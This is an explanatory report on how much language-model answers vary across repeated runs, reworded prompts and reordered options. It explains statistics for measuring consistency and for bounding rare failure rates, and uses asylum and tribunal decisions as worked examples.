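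| Benchmark | Accuracy with original wording | Change in accuracy when the majority result across wordings counts | Questions where the majority result differs from the original | Questions with conflicting results across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | +0.1 points | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | −1.2 points | 9.1% | 21.0% |
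| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | −0.4 points | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4% | −3.5 points | 4.9% | 7.7% |

Rewording SimpleQA questions barely changed GPT-4.1's overall accuracy, but about one answer in seven switched between correct and incorrect, with roughly as many switching each way. Small Qwen models had the highest conflict rates in the study, around 47%. Larger Qwen models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more stable, but they still had conflicts. Some of the conflicts may also come from rounding, since the researchers accessed the GPT models through OpenAI's servers. Although the study is from 2026, GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since.

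The researchers also had models write their own paraphrases of each question before answering. This raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but mostly because the models declined fewer questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so an agency would probably prefer that the model decline.

Newer models did well in the little testing that exists. Madur included ten scenarios in two wordings each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 all kept the same verdict on at least nine of the ten pairs, with reasoning on or off. This is encouraging, but ten pairs are too few to show much. A model that changed its verdict on 20% of such pairs would still score nine or ten about 38% of the time. Testing five models on the same scenarios also provides less evidence than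 testing them on fifty different pairs would. Madur wrote the scenarios without outside review.

A much larger test suggests the same for questions that models find easy. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past US law school admission tests, which measure reasoning and require no legal knowledge. GPT-5 scored 98.8% when given only the question and 98.6% when also told to act as an expert tutor and follow a set method. Since it missed 1.2% of the questions under one prompt and 1.4% under the other, at most 2.6% can have switched between right and wrong. A small model scored 56.7% and 57.9% under the same two prompts, so almost any share of its answers could have switched.

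### Changing the format or the order of options

Changes that a human reader would barely notice can also change a model's answers. According to Faghih and colleagues, Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that trivial changes to prompt format could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Hua and colleagues describe a case in which labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four models, though their own results suggest that rigid scoring inflated such effects. Researchers have also tested a bigger change, translating the prompt, on nuclear scenarios.

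The order of the options has a simpler effect. A model that is unsure may favour one position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, which was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answered "A" in all four orders tested, which would look consistent if only the letters were compared, but it was right only when "heat" came first. In the other three orders, it still gave "heat" between 32% and 44% of the probability, so it had some grasp of the answer, but not enough to outweigh its preference for the first position.

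*Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites research from 2023 that found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when testers reordered the answer options. Good models now show much smaller gaps on questions they can answer. The same paper cites a July 2026 test by Tamba, who tried every order of the options on four commercial models and could detect a preference for particular positions only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few errors for a preference to show. Ku found that shuffling the options made no meaningful difference to accuracy on the admission tests.

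Public agencies may care more about whether a model answers at all. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a test on questions about social bias in which one option was "unknown". Changing the order of the options switched the model between answering and choosing "unknown" on 7.8% of the questions, but testing with one fixed order would have misjudged its overall rate of choosing "unknown" by only 0.21 percentage points. A caseworker's tool that offers "grant", "refuse" and "insufficient evidence" has the same structure, so whoever sets the order of the options could affect whether the model chooses "insufficient evidence" in a given case.

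### Why a repeatable answer can still be arbitrary

Suppose the tribunal buys a system that always produces the same text from the same prompt. A judge can then reproduce the note that a colleague saw, an appellant's lawyer can check it, and engineers can trace an error knowing that the same prompt will reproduce it.

The result of the late appeal would still depend on "explained" being slightly more probable than "not". The system would now give the same result each time, but a slightly different instruction could reverse it. If the tribunal's template had asked for "problems with the application" instead of "the circumstances of the application", the model might have recommended refusal every time. Those two phrases differ in emphasis, but the paraphrase studies found changed results even where people judged the meaning to be the same. Staff who run the note again and get the same text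 may also take this as confirmation, when it shows only that the software is repeatable. Repeated runs can at least reveal random variation, and a majority vote over several runs can reduce it.

Even when everybody's case goes into the same template, the prompts differ because they also contain the applicant's own words. Two people with the same illness and the same missing certificate will describe them differently. Faghih and colleagues point out that phrasing varies with language proficiency, cultural background and dialect, so sensitivity to wording could put some groups at a disadvantage, though their study did not test for this. In an asylum case the words may come from an interpreter, and the applicant has no control over which of several equally faithful translations the model receives.

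## How consistency across runs and wordings is measured

To find out how much its tool's answers depend on chance or on an interpreter's choice of words, an agency has to give the tool the same case many times and compare the answers. The comparison is easy when the tool picks from a short list, such as "grant" and "refuse", and much harder when it writes a paragraph.

### Agreement between fixed answers

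Suppose testers run a tool 20 times on one asylum file, and it recommends "grant" 14 times and "refuse" 6 times. The simplest measure is the majority share, which is 14/20, or 70%. Another is pairwise agreement, the share of all possible pairs of runs that match. Twenty runs form 190 pairs. The 14 grants match one another in 91 of them and the 6 refusals in 15, so pairwise agreement is

(91 + 15) / 190 = 106 / 190 ≈ 56%

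This estimates how often two caseworkers would get the same recommendation if each ran the tool once on this file.

The majority share makes a tool look steadier than it is, because testers identify the majority answer only after seeing the results. If a tool chose at random between the two options, its majority share would average 59% in tests of 20 runs and 69% in tests of five. Its pairwise agreement would average 50% in both. Majority shares from tests with different numbers of runs therefore aren't comparable.

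If a tool succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, two runs match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Doubling this pairwise agreement and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)², the formula Rabanser and colleagues use for outcome consistency.

Some tools rank options instead of choosing one. Shrivastava and colleagues had models rank 19 possible military actions from most to least reasonable, and compared the rankings with a rescaled version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are. Their score is the share of option pairs that two rankings put in opposite order, so it is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones. Nineteen options make 171 pairs, so swapping two adjacent options changes the score by less than 0.01. That small change is reasonable for a swap at the bottom of the list, but a swap at the top counts the same even though it changes the model's first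 recommendation.

### Correcting for chance

Two runs can also match simply because the tool gives nearly every applicant the same answer. Testers correct for this with statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha, which Klaus Krippendorff developed to check whether people who classify texts agree with one another. Here, runs take the place of people:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of runs on the same file that differ. D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, the share of pairs that would differ if all the answers were shuffled randomly across files. Alpha is 1 when runs on the same file always match, and about 0 when they match no more often than shuffled answers would.

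Imagine two offices that each run a tool twice on 100 files:

| | Both runs "grant" | Both runs "refuse" | Runs differ | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 48 | 48 | 4 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Second office | 0 | 96 | 4 | 96% | −0.02 |

In the first office, half of the 200 answers are grants, so shuffled answers would differ in about 50% of pairs, far more than the observed 4%. In the second office, only 4 of the 200 answers are grants, so shuffled answers would differ in 3.9% of pairs. The observed 4% is slightly higher, which puts alpha just below zero.

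In the second result, no file got "grant" twice, so the test provides no evidence that the tool can pick out the applicants who should succeed. But the alpha of −0.02 does not mean that the tool was erratic, since the two runs differ on only 4% of files in each office. If the tool refused everybody, alpha would be undefined, because D_o and D_e would both be 0. Testers should therefore publish the raw agreement and the mix of answers alongside alpha.

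### Requiring every run to succeed

None of these statistics needs an answer key. Where a key exists, testers can also calculate pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. The developers of τ-bench introduced it. If a tool succeeds with probability p on every run of a task, pass^k for that task is p^k. Testers who have seen c successes in n runs can estimate it by counting combinations:

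pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If "grant" was the right answer for the asylum file above, there are 2,002 ways to choose five successful runs and 15,504 ways to choose any five, so pass^5 is about 13%.

The benchmark's score is the average of these values over all tasks. System A from the earlier example always gets the same 90 cases right, so its pass^k is 90% for any k. System B has a 90% chance on each case, so its pass^k falls to 59% at k = 5 and 12% at k = 20.

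Software developers more often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For B at k = 5, this is 99.999%. It suits a programmer who can test five attempts and discard the failures, but a court using it would count one good summary out of five as a success.

The right k depends on how often the agency will put the same question to the tool. If the tool summarises a file once, k should be 1, but if a caseworker, a reviewer and an appeals officer each generate a fresh summary, k should be 3, because all three summaries have to be right.

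### Comparing free text

Two summaries of the same file will rarely match word for word, even if they contain the same facts. Shrivastava and colleagues dealt with this problem when they studied short paragraphs of advice in a simulated military crisis. Counting shared words would not have worked well because two sentences can mean almost the same thing with only one word in common, as in their example of "people like foreign cars" and "consumers prefer imported cars."

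They based their score on BERTScore, which compares tokens by meaning. A language model, in this case a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects what the token means in its context. The similarity of token x_i in one text to token y_j in the other is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(x_i, y_j) = (x_i · y_j) / (|x_i| |y_j|)

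For every token in the first text, the software finds the most similar token in the second, then averages these best matches. It repeats this in the other direction. One average is the recall R and the other is the precision P, and the software combines them:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

In practice these values fall within a narrow range, so the software rescales them to run from about 0 to 1. If B is the rescaled similarity, the inconsistency of 20 answers is

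inconsistency = the average over all 190 pairs of (1 − B)

Identical texts score 0, and a pair of unrelated sentences scores about 1.

To interpret the values in between, the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer a set of general-knowledge questions at four lengths and then rewrite its answers. The average score was 0.08 when it replaced words with synonyms, 0.17 when it restructured the sentences, and 0.37 when it changed the meaning but kept the structure. The researchers took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

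That threshold lies between two averages, which don't show how much the individual scores overlap. The changed-meaning rewrites also made different kinds of changes. One reversed a claim, so that Americans worked fewer hours instead of more, and another switched the subject from peanut butter to chocolate.

The sample pairs of crisis advice show that a person needs to check scores just above the threshold. In a pair that scored 0.39, both answers recommended calming the situation through direct contact with the other side and keeping the country's own personnel safe, which most commanders would probably call the same advice. The answers in a pair that scored 0.72 clearly disagreed, since one recommended having more ships in the area and the other recommended pulling the task force back.

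Low scores can also hide important differences. The researchers added one irrelevant sentence to each answer and found that it affected the score less as the answers got longer. An important sentence would also affect the score less in a longer answer. Two long summaries of an asylum interview that differed only in "was arrested" and "was not arrested" would probably score close to 0, even though that difference may be the one that matters for the applicant. Shrivastava and colleagues cite earlier research in which BERTScore was less sensitive to small errors in otherwise similar texts.

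### Grouping answers by meaning

A stricter method sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing and then treats the groups like fixed answers. A classifier checks whether each text implies the other. If the implication holds in both directions, the two texts go into the same group. For n answers, with |C_i| the size of the group that contains answer i, the inconsistency is

Σ_i (n − |C_i|) / (n² − n)

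This measure is the share of pairs that fall into different groups, so it equals 100% minus the pairwise agreement. With groups of 14 and 6, it is 44% and the pairwise agreement is 56%.

Shrivastava and colleagues tried this method and dropped it. Almost every answer was several sentences long and included something the others lacked, so the inconsistency scores were too high to tell models or experiments apart. They then relaxed the rule to require implication in only one direction instead of both, and no contradiction. The scores stayed high because most pairs of answers still neither implied nor contradicted each other.

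Grouping works better for short answers that make a single claim. For a long document, an agency could first extract the points that affect the decision, such as the recommendation or whether the summary mentions an arrest, and compare only those. The agency would have to decide in advance which points matter, but it would then know what the resulting percentage meant.

### Using a model to judge the answers

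Testers can also ask another language model, called a judge, whether two answers agree. The judge can answer a specific question, such as whether two summaries describe the same arrests, and ignore differences in style. But it also works from a prompt, so its verdicts may vary for the same reasons as the answers it checks.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 model judges from eight developers on 880 items that people had already labelled. The models had to decide whether a statement was true, which of two passages better answered a query and which of two responses was better, and to rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Each model saw every item in two wordings, twice in each. One instruction, for instance, asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". The researchers then calculated

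ΔJSS = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical prompts

Subtracting the second term means that a model's ordinary variation between runs doesn't count as sensitivity to wording.

| Task | Average change in agreement after rewording |
|---|---|
| Coherence, rated 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Coherence, with ratings reduced to high or low | −7.4 points |
| Truth of a statement | −5.7 points |
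| Better response | −4.5 points |
| More relevant passage | −3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues considered a loss of less than 2 points too small to matter. All the average losses were larger, but seven of the 25 models came from one developer, and models with similar training tend to have similar weaknesses. When the researchers allowed for this, only the losses for coherence and truth were clearly above 2 points.

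Most disagreements about coherence were a single step on the scale, such as a 4 in place of a 3. The median exact agreement between wordings was 76%. The median weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.82. An agency can avoid much of this variation by asking a model judge yes-or-no questions instead of requesting ratings.

The study included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the 40 pairs of instructions meant the same thing. The researchers had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, in which the correct option always came first, so a model judge that answered "A" every time looked perfect.

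If testers use a model judge to measure a tool's consistency, some of the inconsistency they find will come from the judge. They can estimate how much by giving it the same pairs of answers again, both in the same words and reworded, and by having people check a sample of its verdicts.

### Separating wording effects from run-to-run noise

Suppose testers write four equivalent versions of a question about one asylum file and run each version ten times. The tool recommends "grant" 10, 9, 2 and 1 times. The wording affects the answer, but the second, third and fourth versions also give mixed answers when repeated, so some of the variation is chance.

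The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), where p is the share of grants. Over all 40 runs p is 0.55, and the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Within the four wordings, the variances are 0, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09, which average 0.085. The remaining 0.1625 comes from differences between the wordings, so wording seems to account for

0.1625 / 0.2475 ≈ 66%

of the variance. This is slightly too high, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often each wording leads to "grant". Four copies of the same prompt would also produce unequal counts by luck. With K wordings and R runs of each, a tester would on average attribute about (K − 1)/(KR − 1) of the variance to wording even if wording had no effect at all. That is 8% for four wordings with ten runs each, but 43% with only two runs each.

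The correction has two steps. The tester first multiplies the variance within wordings by R/(R − 1), which gives 0.085 × 10/9 ≈ 0.0944. The second step subtracts the part of the difference between wordings that luck would produce:

0.1625 − (K − 1)/(KR) × 0.0944 ≈ 0.1554

The corrected share is 0.1554 / (0.1554 + 0.0944), or about 62%.

In August 2026, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, applied a correction of this kind to more than a million verdicts from six model judges. They checked it by labelling identical prompts as if they were different wordings, so that the true effect of wording was zero. With two runs per prompt, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. (All their estimates are parts of the probability that two verdicts disagree.)

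The correction also changed which model appeared more sensitive to wording. Before it, the estimates were 0.025 for Qwen3.6 and 0.019 for Gemma 3. Afterwards, they were 0.005 and 0.018. Qwen3.6 varied more between identical runs, and the uncorrected method had counted some of that variation as an effect of wording. The reversal is well supported for the 50 items in this comparison, but less certain for other items.

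Feng and colleagues then lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6 from 1 to 0. The chance that two identical requests got different verdicts fell from 35% to less than 1%, but the corrected effect of wording rose almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected estimate was 0.055 at both temperatures, so a tester who relied on it would have missed this increase. The increase appeared again in tests with 320 new items and 24 new wordings.

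Under the softmax formula, lowering the temperature can make a tool more consistent across runs but less consistent across wordings. Suppose the tool scores "grant" 0.4 higher than "refuse" with one wording and 0.4 lower with another. At a temperature of 1, it recommends "grant" in 60% of runs with the first wording and 40% with the second. At a temperature of 0, it recommends "grant" every time with the first and never with the second.

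Random variation can hide the effect of wording in JudgeSense too. For a yes-or-no question, the expected loss of agreement from rewording is (p − q)², where p and q are the chances of "yes" under the two wordings. The loss is 100 points if the chances are 100% and 0%, but only 4 points if they are 60% and 40%. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software instead of calling it directly, its agreement on identical coherence prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The loss from rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points, although the model had become less reliable. The researchers therefore don't interpret a small loss as stability when agreement on identical prompts is below 90%.

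Knowing the source of the variation helps an agency choose a remedy. A majority vote over repeated runs reduces random variation, but it would not make the decision on the asylum file above fairer. The first two wordings would almost always lead to "grant" and the other two to "refuse", so the result would be more predictable but would still depend on the wording. The 62% estimate applies only to this file and these four wordings. More runs would make it more precise, but the testers would need more files and wordings to learn how the tool behaves in general.

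A simpler control, which needs no variance formula, is to repeat an identical request as many times as the varied ones. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) gave models non-disclosure agreements and asked whether each contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a given statement, for example that the recipient may copy confidential information. They put each of 30 such questions to each system 12 times in an identical request, then 12 more times spread over four kinds of request. These differed in which other statements were visible and which answers the system had to return, while the contract and the statement in question stayed the same.

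Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all 12 times on 29 of the 30 questions when the request was identical, but on only 23 when it varied. Its average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 85.3%, so a reader who saw only the accuracy would have thought it had improved. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer every time on all 30 questions when the request was identical and on 27 when it varied, with no change in accuracy. Both halves of the test used 12 runs, so ordinary randomness affected them equally.

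### Repeated errors count as agreement

A tool that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score on every agreement measure. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept this because they want to measure stability separately from correctness.

In a preliminary test on ten contracts, Zhang and colleagues asked 30 questions 12 times each, using the same four kinds of request. Jev, a system that picks from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, gave the same answer all 12 times on 24 questions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so on 25. Each was correct all 12 times on 21 questions, so Jev repeated a wrong answer on three questions and Gemini on four.

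The researchers later put one question about each of 93 other contracts to four systems:

| System | Average accuracy | Same answer all 12 times | Correct all 12 times | Same wrong answer all 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 75.3% | 84 | 67 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 77 | 66 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.0% | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 76 | 70 | 6 |

Jev was the most consistent of the four models and the least accurate. When it gave the same answer 12 times, that answer was correct 80% of the time, compared with 92% for Sonnet. Taking a majority vote over three runs changed each model's accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 points, differences small enough to be chance. On the questions in the last column, every vote would have returned the same wrong answer.

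In 13 of its 17 repeated errors, Jev decided that the contract supported or contradicted something the contract did not mention. Some of the errors may be disputes about the answer key, since lawyers can disagree about what a clause implies. Zhang and colleagues used the existing labels without having anyone review them.

Agreement across repeated runs is a clue to whether an answer is right. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) tested 16 models on six benchmarks, with 30 identical runs per question. When a correct answer was compared with an incorrect one, the correct answer showed more agreement 86% of the time for simple arithmetic problems but only 58% of the time for school statistics questions. Chance would be 50%. Placing an irrelevant sentence before the question and checking whether the answers changed worked somewhat better, with results from 60% to 92%.

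*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models by having them produce something meant to meet a stated condition and then judge whether it did. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also seemed to repeat more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after adjusting for benchmark scores. Ten models are a small sample, and this kind of agreement is different from agreement across repeated runs.

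The two findings are compatible because they compare different things. Wu and colleagues compared answers from the same model and found that the less stable ones were more often wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared different models and found that the more consistent ones made more of these mistakes. An agency could therefore use disagreement between runs to decide which answers to check first, but it shouldn't choose a system on consistency alone or stop checking answers that never vary. In the test on 93 contracts, a reviewer who checked only the nine questions on which Jev's answers varied would have missed all 17 of its repeated errors.

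## How many runs it takes to find a rare failure

A tool that gives an unacceptable answer once in a thousand runs will pass a test of twenty runs 98% of the time. To work out how much testing it needs, an agency can start from the failure probability p, the chance that one run on a given kind of input fails. A run avoids failure with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all n of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

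1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a tribunal's tool normally recommends admitting a certain late appeal but recommends refusal in 5% of runs. Five runs will miss the second answer 77% of the time (0.95^5), and twenty runs will miss it 36% of the time. The tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Rarer failures escape much longer tests, as these chances of seeing no failure at all show:

| True failure probability | 5 runs | 20 runs | 300 runs | 3,000 runs |
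|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 36% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 97% | 74% |

### What a test without failures can establish

In practice the tester knows n and wants to know p. After n runs without a failure, p might be zero, or it might be fairly high and the tester lucky. The usual method is to find the value of p at which such luck would happen only 5% of the time:

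(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. To claim with 95% confidence that a tool fails less than once in 1,000 runs, an agency needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Here, 95% confidence means that a tool with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass this test at most 5% of the time.

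Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, if the series included more than 30 patients. The exact formula is better for shorter series. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. A tribunal that saw no errors in 20 runs therefore could not rule out an error rate of one in eight.

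The same arithmetic applies to published safety tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight sets of test questions, including AdvBench, which has 520 harmful requests. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of completing AdvBench without giving one, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean result would be 59%. The largest of the eight sets had 2,100 questions, still too few to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

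A tester who sees a failure can still show that the failure rate is below a given limit, but needs more runs to do so. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automated control policies, 90% confidence in a rate below 5% takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. For 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000, the numbers are about 3,000, 4,700 and 6,300.

The tester has to choose one of these plans in advance. Someone who plans 3,000 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,700 gives the tool a second chance to pass. A tool with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass this extended test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

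In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit on the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure. They focused on new kinds because developers can usually fix or prepare for failures they have already seen. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. The classic estimate of the same chance, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 2,000 runs turned up four kinds of failure that each occurred once, the estimate would be 0.2%. With both methods, someone has to decide whether two failures are of the same kind, which is easier for a deleted file than for a misleading summary.

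### Why repeated runs of a few prompts count for less

The rule of three assumes independent runs. Ten runs on one easy asylum file aren't independent, because a tool that succeeds on the first will probably succeed on the other nine. Statisticians measure this dependence with the within-prompt correlation ρ, the share of total variance that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same chance of failure and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does.

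Survey researchers faced the same problem when they interviewed several people in one household or village. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, Kish dealt with it in 1965 through the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. For m runs of each prompt it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

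Suppose an agency tests 300 prompts ten times each and sees no failures. If it assumes a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to 3,000 / 5.5 ≈ 545 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%.

Kaur warns that this is a rough method and recommends the beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own failure probability. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that ten runs of one prompt all succeed is then

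(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3) … (1 − p/10)

The second run counts half as much as the first, the third counts a third as much, and so on, so ten runs of a prompt count as about 2.9 independent runs. Ten runs of each of the 300 prompts therefore count as about 880 independent runs, which gives a limit of about 0.34%. This is lower than 0.55% but more than three times the limit from the simple rule.

Both figures depend on the assumed correlation, which can't be estimated from a test with no failures. The agency has to take the correlation from other tests or count each prompt only once. Counting 300 prompts once gives a limit of 1%, whatever the correlation is.

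Measured correlations between runs of the same prompt vary widely. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports values from 0.50 to 0.93 when models rated the same item ten times, which made the ten ratings equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, the correlation was 0.258, so 2,400 runs, at 20 per prompt, were equivalent to 407 independent runs. Repetition adds least at a temperature of 0, where most runs of a prompt are nearly identical. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, used 30 runs on each of 225 items, and treating all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the margins of error about 5.5 times too small.

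Prompts can resemble one another too. If testers make 3,000 files from 120 templates by changing names and dates, each template supplies 25 files. Even a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template gives a design effect of 3.4, so the 3,000 files provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. When a test produces failures, testers can account for this correlation with clustered standard errors, a social science method that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied to language models.

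Published results don't always allow this correction. In an example from Kaur, Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts with five responses each, and reported that four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. But a user receives one response, and the rate per response is unknown because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

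### Whether the test inputs match the real ones

An upper limit applies only to the mix of inputs that the testers sampled, which may differ from the operational profile, the mix in actual use. Suppose a summarising tool leaves out an important fact in 0.05% of interviews held in English and 2% of interviews held through an interpreter. If 5% of the test interviews used an interpreter, the failure rate in the test would be

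0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.15%

An office where 60% of interviews use an interpreter would see a failure rate of about 1.2% with the same tool. More runs on the original mix would make the 0.15% estimate more precise but would not help that office.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to predict it at one site from tests at another. For language models, the mix of test inputs also has to reflect how users word their requests. A test that puts every case into the same tidy English can miss failures caused by the varied wording the tool will receive every day.

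In the worst case, a test gives no information about actual use, because a tool could fail on every file of a kind that the testers left out. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The difference is partly intentional, since testers write such prompts to imitate attackers, but finding no failures on them is still weak evidence about ordinary use.

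The best remedy is to draw test cases at random from real files. If the agency knows how the future mix of cases will differ, it can test each type separately and weight the results, but it then needs enough cases of every type. Showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 for interpreted interviews alone would take about 3,000 of them. Weighting cannot account for a kind of case that does not exist yet, such as claims from a country where war breaks out next year.

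### Whether short tests understate the risk

In the April 2026 preprint *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater argues that tests with one to three runs per prompt systematically understate risk. Broadwater instead proposes Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, in which testers run the same prompts many times at several temperatures and count the unsafe or otherwise unacceptable responses.

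Broadwater first ran a small Google model, Gemma 3N E4B, 100 times on each prompt. The failure rate was 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The main comparison added GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 7B and used about 225 different prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a set of safety tests based on regulations and company policies. Each model answered every prompt three times at temperature 0 in the short test, and 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8 in the long test.

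In the short test, 14.4% of responses failed, and 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. The long test revealed occasional failures on prompts that had looked safe. Models with similar scores in the short test differed by up to a factor of two in the long one. Estimates for most prompts took 20 to 50 runs to settle.

These results are a good reason to repeat prompts, but they don't show that short tests understate the average failure rate. If a prompt fails in 25% of runs, a single run has a 25% chance of recording a failure. Averaged over all the prompts, one run each gives an unbiased estimate of the same rate that 100 runs each would estimate. Further runs make the estimate more precise without pushing it up. What does rise is the number of prompts that have failed at least once. In an invented test of 200 prompts, 20 prompts fail in a quarter of runs and the other 180 never fail:

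| Runs per prompt | Expected share of runs that fail | Expected number of prompts with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 5 |
| 3 | 2.5% | about 12 |
| 20 | 2.5% | about 20 |

Running each prompt once would make this system look the same as one that always fails on five prompts and never fails on the other 195. Distinguishing the two requires repeated runs, as with systems A and B in the earlier example.

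Broadwater reports that the estimated failure rate for Gemma climbed from near zero as runs accumulated. An average over independent runs would climb like this only by chance, although a count of prompts that had failed at least once would climb as runs were added. The paper doesn't state an overall average from the long test to compare with the 14.4%. Failures at a temperature of 0 don't show that a model is erratic, though the paper suggests they do, because a prompt that fails on every run also adds to the rate. Several prompts in the short test did fail all three times.

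Small tests can still mislead people in the way Broadwater fears. If a tool fails in 1% of runs, 61% of tests with 50 independent runs will show no failures and so underestimate the failure rate. The other 39% will show at least one failure and overestimate it. An agency that reports "no failures" without the upper limit of 5.8% will usually make the tool look better than it is.

The failure rates are weak evidence about current systems, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other three models are small. In its own tests, an agency should use its runs on new cases to put an upper limit on the overall failure rate, but it has to repeat some cases to find the unstable ones. It could run several thousand cases once and a few hundred of those 20 times.

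### Failure rates too low for testing to establish

Some engineers need failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. As Rabanser and colleagues note, the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

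Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone cannot show that software meets such a target. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average to see a failure.

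Littlewood and Strigini asked what a perfect test record should lead people to expect. For an observer with no earlier opinion about a system that has run for t_0 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is

t_0 / (t_0 + t)

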